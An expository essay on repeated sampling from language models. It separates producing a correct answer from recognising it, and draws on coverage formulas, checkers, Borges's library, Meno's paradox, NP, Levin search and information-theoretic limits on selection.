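# Generating a correct answer and recognising it: why sampling needs a check

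## Producing an answer and recognising it: the terms

Repeated sampling is a way to get better results from a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots and coding assistants. Software gives the model the same problem many times and returns one of the answers, which usually differ. It is common in mathematics and programming, where most answers are either right or wrong. Repeated sampling depends on two abilities that are easy to confuse: producing a correct answer in at least one attempt, and recognising that answer among the incorrect ones.

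Producing a correct answer can be very different from recognising it. For example, a program that prints every four-digit number will print the combination of a four-digit bicycle lock, but somebody has to try the numbers to find out which one opens it.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give more or less the same text. Above zero, the runs diverge, and because each token depends on the ones before it, an early difference can lead to a different method and a different answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated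 sampling as drawing many independent candidate answers at a positive temperature, then picking a final one with a check suited to the field, such as running tests on a program.

The k answers sampled for one problem form the candidate pool. Someone who asked for a tax calculation and received fifty different totals would be no better off, so a system in actual use must return a single answer, as Bay and Yearick (2026) stress in *When More Sampling Hurts*. It therefore needs a rule that turns the finished pool into one result, which Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a reducer in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. In the basic version of the technique, the candidates do not influence one another before the reducer is applied, so researchers can study generating and choosing separately.

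### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that the pool holds at least one correct candidate. The literature also uses the names pass@k and oracle best-of-k, the "oracle" being an imaginary selector that always finds a correct candidate if there is one. Suppose a model answers a certain problem correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

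$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If p = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance that all fifty attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, so coverage is roughly 92%. The pool very probably contains a correct answer, even though the model gets this problem wrong nineteen times out of twenty. But on average 47 or 48 of the fifty answers are incorrect, and picking one at random would still be right only 5% of the time. Raising accuracy from 5% to 92% depends entirely on choosing a correct answer whenever the pool contains one.

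Each further attempt adds less coverage than the one before. In this example, the first attempt adds five percentage points and the fifty-first adds less than 0.4. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the number of attempts needed to reduce the chance of a miss to δ as log δ divided by log(1 − p), rounded up. Reducing it to 1% takes 90 attempts here.

In practice nobody knows p. Brown and colleagues draw a large number N of candidates for each problem, grade them all, count the C correct ones, and work out how often a random subset of size k would contain at least one of them:

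$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If one of ten candidates is correct, a random subset of five will include it half the time. Computing coverage requires grading the candidates with an answer key or an equivalent, so a system in use generally cannot compute it, though an examiner can.

Coverage over many problems should be computed for each problem and then averaged. Suppose a model always fails on half of a test set and always succeeds on the other half. Two attempts per problem give a coverage of 1/2, the same as one attempt, but putting the average success rate p = 1/2 into the formula gives 3/4. The example comes from *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, and Bay and Yearick prove the general version: when k is at least 2, applying the formula to an average success rate overstates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty.

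### Choosing from the pool

Selection means returning one candidate from the pool without being told which one is correct, as a shopper does when choosing a melon without cutting it open. The probability that a system returns a correct answer this way is its coverage multiplied by the probability that it chooses correctly when the pool contains a correct candidate.

Coverage (the chance that at least one candidate is correct) and accurate selection share one budget. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. The budget is 12 units, generating a candidate uses 1 unit, and each candidate is correct with probability 0.2. A check that uses 0.1 units per candidate allows ten candidates, which gives 89% coverage. When a correct candidate is present, this check selects one 65% of the time, so the system succeeds on 58% of problems.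 A check that uses 0.8 units allows only six candidates, which lowers coverage to 74%, but it selects correctly 95% of the time, so the system succeeds on 70%.

Many selectors combine simpler parts, such as critics and comparators. A critic accepts or rejects a single candidate. A comparator picks the better of two, as a patient at the optician's says which of two lenses is clearer. A comparator can be useful even when nobody could score either candidate alone.

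A critic or comparator doesn't have to be very good. Its edge is the amount by which it beats chance. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) defines a comparator's edge as the number σ such that, given one correct and one incorrect candidate, the comparator picks the correct one with probability at least 1/2 + σ. A comparator with an edge of 0.1 picks correctly at least 60 times in 100 on average, while an edge of zero guarantees nothing better than a coin toss. For critics, the paper starts with the convenient case of a critic that never rejects a correct candidate, and defines its edge as the probability that it rejects an incorrect one.

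Such a critic can also serve as a comparator for two candidates. If the critic rejects exactly one, the comparator picks the other, and if it rejects neither, the comparator picks at random. If the critic catches 80% of incorrect candidates, the comparator is right in those 80% of cases and in half of the remaining 20%, for an accuracy of 90%, an edge of 0.4 over chance.

People use the word "critic" inconsistently in this literature. Hu (2026) points out in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* that it can also refer to procedures that rewrite an answer. Rewriting differs from selecting because it can create a correct answer that was never in the pool, so coverage sets an upper limit on what any selector can achieve but not on what rewriting can.

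Some candidates come with a certificate, which is better evidence than an opinion because a mechanical procedure, called a checker, can check it. The certificate may be attached to the candidate or computed from it. For example, when a customer returns a jacket, the till scans the code on the receipt and finds the sale, regardless of how honest the customer seems. A checker can err by accepting a wrong candidate or by rejecting a correct one.

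A sound checker never accepts an incorrect candidate. A bicycle lock is sound if it opens only on its own combination, even if it is rusty and sometimes stays shut on the right one. A complete checker never rejects a correct candidate. A worn lock that always opens on its own combination is complete, even if it also opens on a few neighbouring numbers. A user can therefore trust what a sound checker accepts and what a complete checker rejects. The worn lock's false positive rate, the probability that it accepts an incorrect candidate, is above zero.

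Real checkers often lack one or both properties. Brown and colleagues ran the official tests of CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, on the solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. One cause was that some problems allowed several valid outputs but their tests accepted only one. Those tests are an incomplete checker, and a system that relied on them would reject correct programs.

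### Two ways to fail

A system that samples several candidate answers and selects one can return an incorrect answer for two reasons. In a generation failure, the pool contains no correct candidate. In a selection failure, the pool contains a correct candidate, but the selector picks an incorrect one. The user sees a wrong answer either way, but a better selector fixes only selection failures. Once the candidates are graded, Sunkaraneni and colleagues classify each problem as solved, reachable but missed (a selection failure), or unreachable with that pool (a generation failure).

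When the answers are programs, selection failure can have two causes. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, studied small models that write their own tests and use the results to choose among their own programs. Sometimes a correct and an incorrect program pass and fail exactly the same tests, so no rule that looks only at test results can separate them. In other cases the results differ but the rule misuses them, for instance by giving an unreliable test too much weight. Better tests would fix the first problem, and a better rule would fix the second. Neither would have helped with the 57% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, that still had no correct candidate after 500 attempts.

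A selector can also make the result worse by replacing a correct first answer in the pool with an incorrect one. Hu counted replacements in both directions on LiveCodeBench, with pools of five candidates and a language model as selector. Over 2,888 trials, the selector replaced an incorrect first answer with a correct one 199 times and did the reverse 98 times. The net gain was 3.5 percentage points, about half of what it would have been without the harmful replacements.

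A single number for how well a selector does is oracle-gap recovery, the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{selector's success rate}-\text{success rate of one attempt}}{\text{coverage}-\text{success rate of one attempt}}.$$

Suppose a single attempt solves 40 out of 100 problems, the pools hold a correct candidate for 80, and the selector returns a correct one for 70. The possible gain is 40 problems, the actual gain is 30, and recovery is 75%. Of the 30 unsolved problems, 20 are generation failures and 10 are selection failures. If the selector had returned a correct candidate for only 36 problems, recovery would have been −10%, and a single attempt without a selector would have solved more problems.

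Recovery should be reported with the scores used to calculate it. A system that goes from 40 to 43 where 44 was possible also has a recovery of 75%, but hardly anyone would pay for so small a gain. Recovery also depends on what "one attempt" means. It can be a separate run of the model or the average success rate of the candidates in the pool, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues use each in different parts of their work. If the separate run solved 40 problems and the pool's candidates averaged 44, a selector with a recovery of 75% by the first definition could have 72% by the second.

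### Blind spots

As k grows, coverage approaches 100% if p is above zero, however small, but stays at zero if p = 0. A blind spot is a problem on which the generator has zero probability of producing a correct candidate. Over a set of problems, coverage approaches 100% minus the share of blind spots. If a tenth of the problems are blind spots and p = 0.05 on the rest, fifty attempts give 83% coverage, and no number of attempts gives more than 90%.

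Sampling settings can give a language model blind spots, even though its raw probabilities are normally all above zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every sequence of tokens some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. But the software that draws the tokens often discards the unlikely ones first. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the usual rules: top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so discarding one token reduces the answer's probability to zero. If every correct answer contains a discarded token, the problem is a blind spot under those settings.

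Blind spots are hard to tell from bad luck. Even at p = 0.01, a run of 128 attempts contains no correct candidate 28% of the time. When Brown and colleagues gave the CodeContests problems to Pythia, a family of older models trained on relatively little code, none of the eight models produced a correct program in 10,000 attempts per problem. This suggests that p is at most tiny but doesn't prove that it is zero, though the difference may not matter much to anyone with a budget.

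Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, show that a run of failures can be misleading. They selected 1,000 hard mathematics problems that a mid-sized model had failed to solve in all 128 attempts. Another 128 attempts with the same setup solved 19% of them. They then trained a smaller model to suggest ideas for each problem, such as a theorem or an approach, and divided the same number of attempts among the suggestions. This solved 39.2% of the problems. Some of the additional problems may have been true blind spots of the unaided model and others merely rare successes, but the experiment can't separate the two. It does show that a blind spot is specific to a particular way of generating answers, including the prompt and settings, and that a different way may not have it.

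A selector cannot help with a blind spot, where no number of attempts will produce a correct candidate. On every other problem, enough attempts will almost certainly put a correct candidate in the pool. The result then depends on identifiability, which is whether the evidence available to the selector distinguishes correct candidates from incorrect ones better than chance. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that more attempts need not supply that evidence. Its sources differ enormously in strength, from a count of how often each answer appears to the verdict of a proof checker or the outcome of a laboratory experiment.

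## A library of every possible book, and other early statements of the distinction

Long before computers could sample answers, writers and philosophers described the difference between producing a correct answer and recognising it. In *The Library of Babel* (1941), the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds one copy of every possible book of a certain size. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, and uses only 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space.

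Brian Hayes works out the number of books in a review for American Scientist (2009). A book has 410 × 40 × 80 = 1,312,000 characters, and each can be any of 25 symbols, so the Library holds

$$25^{1{,}312{,}000}\approx 10^{1{,}834{,}097}$$

books. Our own universe, packed solid, has room for only about 10^84.

Nearly all of these books are gibberish, but any answer that someone could write down is on the shelves, split across volumes if necessary. The Library therefore contains an accurate catalogue of itself. It also contains, as Borges's narrator notes, thousands of false catalogues, proofs that those catalogues are false, and a proof that the true one is false. Each book has 1,312,000 characters, and each character could be replaced by any of 24 others, so about 31 million books differ from the first volume of the true catalogue by a single character.

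A reader can easily discard the gibberish, but telling which of the readable books are true is harder. The German author Kurd Lasswitz had already described this problem in "The Universal Library", a story from 1904. A professor calculates that 10^2,000,000 volumes would contain everything that anyone could ever write. His guest, a magazine editor, wants to subscribe because all his future issues would be ready for the printer. He decides against it when he realises that millions of volumes would claim to be the true history of the German Empire in the twentieth century, all contradicting one another.

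The editor can't tell true volumes from false ones, and reading more of them won't help. For every book that gives the correct date of a reader's death, equally well-written books give every other date. A reader who wants to know which is right has to compare the text with something outside it. This is possible for some books. Anyone can recalculate a table of logarithms, or walk to the shelf that a catalogue entry names. The mathematician William Bloch (2005), in *The Unimagined*, points out that the only way to verify a whole catalogue is to look up every book in it. He thinks an immortal librarian would do better to search the shelves in order than to follow catalogue entries.

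A trustworthy catalogue would also have to give each book's location. The Library has so many rooms that a typical room number would fill all but two of the characters in a book, even in a notation that uses all 25 symbols as digits. Giving a book's location therefore takes about as much text as writing the book out, and Bloch concludes that the Library is its own catalogue.

A language model is a much better generator than the Library, because it gives most of its probability to text that makes sense. Its user can skip the gibberish but still faces the editor's problem of choosing among a handful of plausible texts that disagree.

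### Meno's paradox

Plato raised the problem of recognition in the *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates and Meno have failed to define virtue, and Socrates suggests that they keep looking. Meno objects, asking how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and which of the things he doesn't know he will choose as his target (80d). He also asks how Socrates would know, even if he came across it, that this was the thing he hadn't known.

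Socrates restates the objection as a dilemma (80e). People can't search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. This version covers only how a search begins and leaves out Meno's last question, about how it ends, which applies to a reader in the Library who is holding the right book and can't tell.

Socrates replies that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. A square with sides of 2 feet has an area of 4 square feet, and Socrates asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says 4 feet, but that square has an area of 16. He tries 3 feet, which gives 9. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square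 built on this line has an area of 8.

The demonstration suggests an answer to Meno that doesn't need an immortal soul. The boy couldn't name the right line at first, but he knew what it had to do, and he could work out the areas to see that lengths of 4 and 3 failed. The philosopher Gail Fine argues in *The Possibility of Inquiry* (2014) that Socrates' reply depends on the difference between knowledge and true belief. People who don't know the answer can still have enough true beliefs about it to guide a search and recognise the result. These beliefs have to be true, because somebody with a false idea of what counts as success will accept a wrong answer just as confidently.

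Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a computational answer in 1976. He argued that people can know what they are looking for without having a procedure for finding it, as long as they have one for testing candidates. For example, someone who doesn't know the two prime factors of 8,051 can recognise 83 and 97 by multiplying them. That person can have a description that specifies the answer, "two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051", without knowing which numbers they are.

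Simon's reply works only where a test exists, and there may be none for a definition of virtue, which was Meno's original subject. Meno and Socrates could reject a definition when it clashed with an example, but they had no procedure to confirm that a surviving definition was right.

### Quick checks and the class NP

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check. "Short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. One such problem is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90. The certificate is 83, and a single division checks it. The checker must also be sound, which means it accepts no certificate when the right answer is "no".

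Many practical problems have this form, such as deciding whether a partly filled sudoku grid of any size has a solution, whether some setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output 1, or whether a mathematical statement has a proof, shorter than a given length, that a proof checker could confirm.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a certificate. Nobody has yet proved or disproved that P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable certificates can also be solved quickly. Even then, the fast method for solving such a problem would still rely on the check.

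Suppose a valid certificate exists and consists of n binary digits. If P = NP, a program can quickly determine whether any valid certificate starts with 0. If one does, the program writes 0; otherwise it writes 1. It then does the same for the second digit, keeping the first fixed, and after n rounds it has a complete certificate. "Valid" here means "accepted by the checker", so the method doesn't work without a checker. P = NP would make it easy to complete a sudoku, but it would not help anyone decide which of two biographies in the Library is accurate.

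### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory of NP, showed how much a check can do by itself. His universal search can solve any problem whose answers a computer can check, provided that it has an answer, without any insight into the problem. It works by trying every possible program:

1. Write all programs as strings of binary digits, in a format where no program is the beginning of another.
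2. Give each program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. A five-digit program gets 1/32 of the time and a ten-digit program gets 1/1,024. The format in step 1 ensures that the shares never add up to more than the whole.
3. Whenever a program outputs a candidate, run the checker on it, and count this as part of the program's time.
4. Stop at the first candidate that passes.

There are infinitely many programs, so the computer works in rounds. In round i, it runs every program of length ℓ up to i for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A round takes at most 2^i steps, and each program gets twice as many steps in the next round.

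Suppose that some program of length ℓ produces a correct answer and the checker accepts it, all within t steps. The search will reach this answer in the first round that gives the program at least t steps, if no other program succeeds earlier. Adding up all the rounds so far gives the bound

$$\text{total time} < 4\cdot 2^{\ell}\cdot t,$$

apart from the overhead of switching between programs. Nobody needs to know which program it is, or even that it exists.

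The factor 2^ℓ depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so universal search is as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor. If P = NP, universal search would be a fast way to find certificates, and anyone could write it down today. But the constant can be enormous. For a program of 20 binary digits, 4 · 2^ℓ is about 4 million. For one of 1,000 binary digits, about as much information as two lines of ordinary text, it is more than 10^301.

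Without the checker, the computer would produce the same correct answer at the same moment and carry on, because nothing would distinguish it from the earlier ones. With a sound checker that accepts at least one correct answer, even blind enumeration is certain to find a solution if there is one. If there is none, the search runs forever, and waiting never proves that it will fail. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, calls this property semi-decidability, meaning that the procedure halts when the answer is "yes" but may run forever when it is "no".

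The guarantee depends on the checker being correct. Universal search favours short programs, so if the checker wrongly accepts something simple, such as an empty file, the search is likely to stop long before it reaches a correct answer that needs a longer program.

Zhao ranks learning problems by the feedback they offer. The top level contains problems where a computer can verify every output directly, as in type checking. The next level contains problems where the evidence eventually refutes every wrong hypothesis but never confirms the right one. Learning a language from examples belongs to this second level, and is a case where a generator can succeed without any check.

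### Generating without identifying

In 1967 Mark Gold studied how a learner could work out an unknown language from examples. A "language" is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary chooses a language from a list that the learner knows, then presents its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually including every one. After each string, the learner guesses a language on the list. The learner never sees a string from outside the language, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right. If all its guesses are correct from some point on, it has identified the language in the limit.

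Gold proved that this is impossible for many simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out the exact condition that makes it possible, which few families meet. Each language on the list must have a finite set of examples, called a tell-tale, and every smaller language on the list that fits inside that language must lack at least one of those examples.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept the same game but required the learner to output new strings instead of naming the language. The learner succeeds if all its strings are valid from some point on. They proved that a learner can do this for every list of infinite languages, even if the list itself is infinite.

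One of their examples uses whole numbers as the strings. Each language is an evenly spaced sequence that either starts at some number and increases forever or extends forever in both directions. Suppose the learner has seen 7 and 19. Whatever the true spacing is, it divides the gap of 12, so the learner can generate valid numbers forever from these two examples by continuing with 31, 43, 55 and so on.

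But naming the language is impossible. The adversary can present 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "all whole numbers from 0 up". It then presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "all whole numbers from −1 up", then presents −2, and so on. If the learner never makes the next guess in this sequence, the adversary continues upwards forever, and the true language is the one the learner failed to name. If the learner makes every guess, the adversary eventually presents every whole number, positive and negative, and the learner has been wrong infinitely many times.

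In this example, the languages that fit the evidence always have further numbers in common, which the learner can safely output. This isn't true of other lists, so the general method is different. At step t, the learner takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack a string it has seen. It then selects each remaining language that is contained in all the remaining languages before it. Each selected language lies inside the one selected before it, and the learner outputs a new string from the innermost. Eventually the examples rule out every earlier language that doesn't wholly contain the true one, and from then on the true language is always selected. The innermost language is then the true language or a part of it, so every string in it is valid.

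"Identification" in these theorems means naming the language, not picking a correct candidate from a pool. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator is eventually right every time, so selection is unnecessary from that point on. The result doesn't make selection unnecessary for a generator that is right only some of the time.

But the generator cannot generally tell when it has become reliable. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) study a stricter task in which the learner must eventually certify that its outputs are valid. The certificate must be sound, meaning the outputs belong to every language on the list that fits the evidence. They prove that some families of languages allow reliable generation but not certification.

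One such family consists of the sets that contain every positive whole number except one. The learner can assume that the smallest number it hasn't seen is the missing one, and generate from the rest. If the missing number is 7, this works as soon as 1 to 6 have appeared. But as far as the learner can tell, 7 might still appear and any other unseen number might be the missing one, so it can never certify a new number. If it could ask whether 7 belongs to the set, the answer "no" would show that 7 is the missing number, and the learner could then certify every other number. Mansouri and colleagues show, however, that for some families no series of such questions leads to a certificate.

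Recognising valid items can be harder or easier than generating them. In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) compare generation with prediction, which means learning from labelled examples to tell whether a given item belongs to a set. They show that either can be possible without the other. If a set contains all the even numbers and an unknown finite selection of odd ones, generation is trivial because any even number is valid, but learning that 5 belongs doesn't help predict whether 9 does. Prediction is easier when the set contains every number except an unknown one. A critic that accepts everything is wrong only about the missing number, and once corrected it makes no more mistakes. But no number of examples fixed in advance guarantees that a generator's next output will be valid.

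Assessing a generator can also be harder than building one. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that is given examples from the true language and must eventually determine whether a given generator ever produces anything invalid. They prove this is possible for exactly those families of languages in which the true one can be identified. For the evenly spaced sequences, a learner can generate valid numbers after two examples, but no detector given only valid examples can reliably assess every generator.

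The result changes if the detector also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. It can then test whether the generator can produce any of them, and it will eventually find one if the generator is faulty. This works for every list of languages, but finding no fault so far never proves that the generator is valid.

Generating without feedback also reduces variety. The learner may keep narrowing the set of strings it draws from until it uses only a small part of the language. A chatbot that repeats one true sentence never says anything false, but it can't answer people's questions. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most families of languages, a generator that covers the whole language must also produce invalid strings. The result holds for a large class of generators, including those that write one token at a time. This obstacle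 also disappears when the learner sees labelled examples of invalid strings, but somebody has to be able to recognise those strings in order to label them.

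## A hidden wrong answer: when no amount of sampling helps the choice

The learners in Gold's game at least see examples from the true language. A selector may have only the generator's output, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove with a simple construction that this output can contain no information about which candidates are correct. Similarly, a bowl might hold ten eggs that look identical, one of them rotten. Someone who takes out an egg, looks at it and puts it back a thousand times will have seen each egg about a hundred times and still won't know which one is rotten.

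### One incorrect answer among M

Suppose a problem has M possible answers, numbered 1 to M. Exactly one is incorrect, and the selector isn't given its number. There are M possible worlds, each numbered by its incorrect answer, so answer 3 is incorrect in world 3. In every world, the generator picks each answer with probability 1/M.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the selector the list of answers, the generator's probabilities and the fact that exactly one answer is incorrect, and let it draw any number of extra samples. But the generator behaves the same way in every world, so any given series of samples is as likely in world 3 as in world 8. The selector's decisions depend only on these samples, and perhaps on some coin tosses of its own, so the probability of each decision is also the same in every world. It therefore rejects answer 5 equally often whether that answer is correct or incorrect.

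Now consider a critic that never rejects a correct answer, and what it does with answer 5:

1. In every world except world 5, answer 5 is correct, so the critic rejects it with probability 0.
2. The critic's evidence is no different in world 5, so it rejects answer 5 with probability 0 there too.
3. But in world 5, answer 5 is the incorrect one. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so the critic never rejects the incorrect answer in any world.

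Such a critic accepts everything, and allowing it some mistakes doesn't help. A critic that always rejects answer 5 and accepts the rest rejects the incorrect answer in one world out of M and a correct answer in all the others. If the worlds are equally likely, any critic without further information rejects the incorrect answer exactly as often, on average, as it rejects a randomly chosen correct one.

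The proof for comparators uses two worlds. Suppose that a comparator with an edge of σ in every world is given answers 3 and 8. It would have to pick answer 8 with probability at least 1/2 + σ in world 3, and answer 3 with probability at least 1/2 + σ in world 8. Its evidence is the same in both worlds, so its probabilities of picking each answer are too, and together they must add up to at least 1 + 2σ. They can't add up to more than 1, so σ can't be above zero.

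The words "in every world" matter because a comparator can be right by luck in some worlds. One that always picks the answer with the lower number is right about every correct-incorrect pair if the incorrect answer is number M, and wrong about every such pair if it is number 1. Over all the worlds, it is right half the time.

The system can still return a correct answer most of the time. An answer picked at random is correct with probability 1 − 1/M, which is 90% for M = 10 and 99.9% for M = 1,000. The proposition means only that the selector is not guaranteed to do better than this.

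The selector loses the benefit of extra sampling. With M = 10 and two draws, both draws are incorrect 1% of the time, so coverage is 99%. In 18% of cases the pool contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and the selector can only pick between them at random. This lowers the success rate by 9 percentage points to 90%, the same as with a single draw, so the oracle-gap recovery is zero.

### One correct answer among M

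The loss is far larger if the construction is reversed, so that only one of the M answers is correct. The generator still picks uniformly in every world. Each draw is correct with probability 1/M, and for M = 1,000 and 5,000 draws,

$$\text{coverage}=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{5000}\approx 99.3\%.$$

A selector without further information is right one time in 1,000. To see why, let a₁ be the probability that it returns answer 1, a₂ the probability that it returns answer 2, and so on. These probabilities are the same in every world. In world 1 the selector succeeds with probability a₁, in world 2 with probability a₂, and its average success over the 1,000 worlds is

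$$\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_{1000}}{1000}\le\frac{1}{1000},$$

because the probabilities in the numerator add up to at most 1. A selector that favours certain answers does better in some worlds and correspondingly worse in others. Drawing a million samples would bring coverage to practically 100% and leave the success rate at 0.1%.

Counting the answers doesn't help either. In a pool of 5,000, the correct answer appears five times on average, but so does every incorrect one. The most frequent answer will typically appear 13 or 14 times by chance, and a vote would return it.

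Language models rarely spread their answers this evenly. Some answers are much more likely than others, and training on large amounts of mostly sensible text tends to make correct answers somewhat more likely. Whether a selector can use these differences depends on how an answer's probability relates to its correctness.

### Telling two worlds apart

Suppose that there are two equally likely worlds and somebody has to guess, from some observations, which one is real. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 21*, a set of university notes on statistical learning, gives the exact limit on how well anyone can do. It depends on the total variation distance between the observations in the two worlds. To find this distance, take every event that the observer might see, work out how much more probable it is in one world than in the other, and keep the largest difference. The distance is 0 if the observations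 have the same probabilities in both worlds, and 1 if a perfect observer could always tell the worlds apart. The limit is

$$\text{average success}\le\frac12+\frac12\times\text{total variation distance}.$$

The proof takes only a few lines. A rule for guessing divides the possible observations into a set S, on which it guesses world 1, and the rest, on which it guesses world 0. Write P₁(S) and P₀(S) for the probability of S in each world. The rule is right in world 1 with probability P₁(S) and in world 0 with probability 1 − P₀(S), so its average success is

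$$\frac12 P_1(S)+\frac12\bigl(1-P_0(S)\bigr)=\frac12+\frac12\bigl(P_1(S)-P_0(S)\bigr).$$

By definition, the last difference can't be larger than the total variation distance. A rule that also uses randomness is a mixture of deterministic rules, so it can't do better than the best of them. The best rule guesses whichever world makes the observations more probable, and it achieves this bound.

In both constructions above, the distance between any two worlds is zero whether we take one draw or a million, so the success rate is 1/2.

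A vote can do better than this, but only in some cases. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 60% of the time if "yes" is correct and 40% of the time if "no" is correct. The distance for one draw is 0.2, so a single answer is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 answers is right about 85% of the time, and one over 101 answers about 98%.

A different model answers "yes" 60% of the time whatever the truth is. The majority of 101 draws from this model will almost always be "yes", and if "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, the majority is right half the time. Someone who sees 61 "yes" and 40 "no" answers can't tell which of the two models produced them.

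A vote therefore carries information when the model's mixture of answers changes with the truth, and the size of the majority does not show whether it does. The mixture can even change in the wrong direction. If a third model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 101 draws is wrong about 98% of the time. The total variation distance is the same as for the first model, but only somebody who knew about the reversal could use this information, by returning the less common answer. Bay and Yearick make the general point that a plurality vote converges on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, further samples make the error more certain.

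Drawing more answers to the new question won't show which kind of model one has, but testing the model on similar questions with known answers might. If the majority answer was right on 80% of those, it deserves some trust on the next one. But part of the evidence for that trust comes from the answer key to the earlier questions, which sampling didn't supply.

Even a helpful tendency can be expensive to detect if it is slight. Krishnamurthy shows that after n independent draws, the total variation distance is at most

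$$\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}},$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the two worlds differ in a single draw. If the model is right 60% of the time, D is about 0.08, and no method can reach 95% average success with fewer than 20 draws. If it is right 51% of the time, D is about 0.0008 and the minimum rises to roughly 2,000 draws. A simple majority vote needs about 65 draws in the easier case and 6,800 in the harder one. If D is zero, n makes no difference.

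The same limit affects checks that use fresh data. They can catch a wrong answer that matched the first sample by luck, but not one that predicts the same data as the right answer. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) reports tests of programs written to reproduce how a simulated system behaves, some of which had matched every observation in the sample used to accept them. For one system, a fresh sample showed that all eight such programs were wrong, although each agreed with more than 99% of the new data. For another, a fresh sample rejected none of 19, because the observations could not distinguish the true rule from others that fit equally well.

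With many possible answers, the counterpart of the two-world bound is Fano's inequality. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University state it in terms of the information that the observations carry about which world is real. A bit is the most information that one yes-or-no reply can carry. If M worlds are equally likely, then

$$\text{success}\le\frac{\text{bits of information}+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

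A selector therefore needs at least 8 bits to choose correctly among 1,000 answers 90% of the time. That takes at least eight yes-or-no questions, even if every reply is reliable. Whether eight or so are enough depends on what the questions are about.

### Asking about parts of an answer

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares questions about whole candidates with questions about their components. If a medical report makes M yes-or-no claims about an X-ray, a pool containing every possible combination of claims has 2^M candidates, and exactly one gets every claim right. At the start, the selector has no reason to prefer any of them.

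The selector can ask whether a candidate report is entirely correct, but a "no" eliminates only that report. If it instead asks whether a component is true, meaning a single claim such as that there is fluid around the lung, either answer eliminates half of the remaining reports, because exactly half of them make the opposite claim.

Let K be the number of candidates. After q different questions about whole candidates, the selector has hit on the correct one with probability q/K. Otherwise it has to guess among the remaining K − q, and its total chance of success is

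$$\frac{q}{K}+\frac{K-q}{K}\times\frac{1}{K-q}=\frac{q+1}{K}.$$

With q = 0, this is the 1/K of the reversed construction. After q questions about components, K/2^q candidates remain, so a guess is right with probability 2^q/K. For M = 10 there are 1,024 candidates:

| Questions asked | Success, asking about whole candidates | Success, asking about components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
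| 5 | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 100% |
| 972 | 95% | 100% |

The difference is in how much information each reply gives. A reply about one component is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so it gives one bit. A reply about one of 1,024 whole candidates is almost certain to be "no", so it gives only about a hundredth of a bit on average.

This advantage shrinks quickly if the replies are unreliable. If each reply about a component is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 0.5, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024, the same as guessing.

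Zhang and colleagues note that real candidate pools may not look like this. Sixteen sampled answers cover only a few combinations of claims, and if the leading candidates all agree on a claim, checking it won't help to choose among them. They tested a method based on this idea on four collections of questions about medical images, with 16 sampled answers per question and a larger model to check individual claims or whole answers. Accuracy was between 0.26 and 0.58 percentage points higher than with a simple majority vote.

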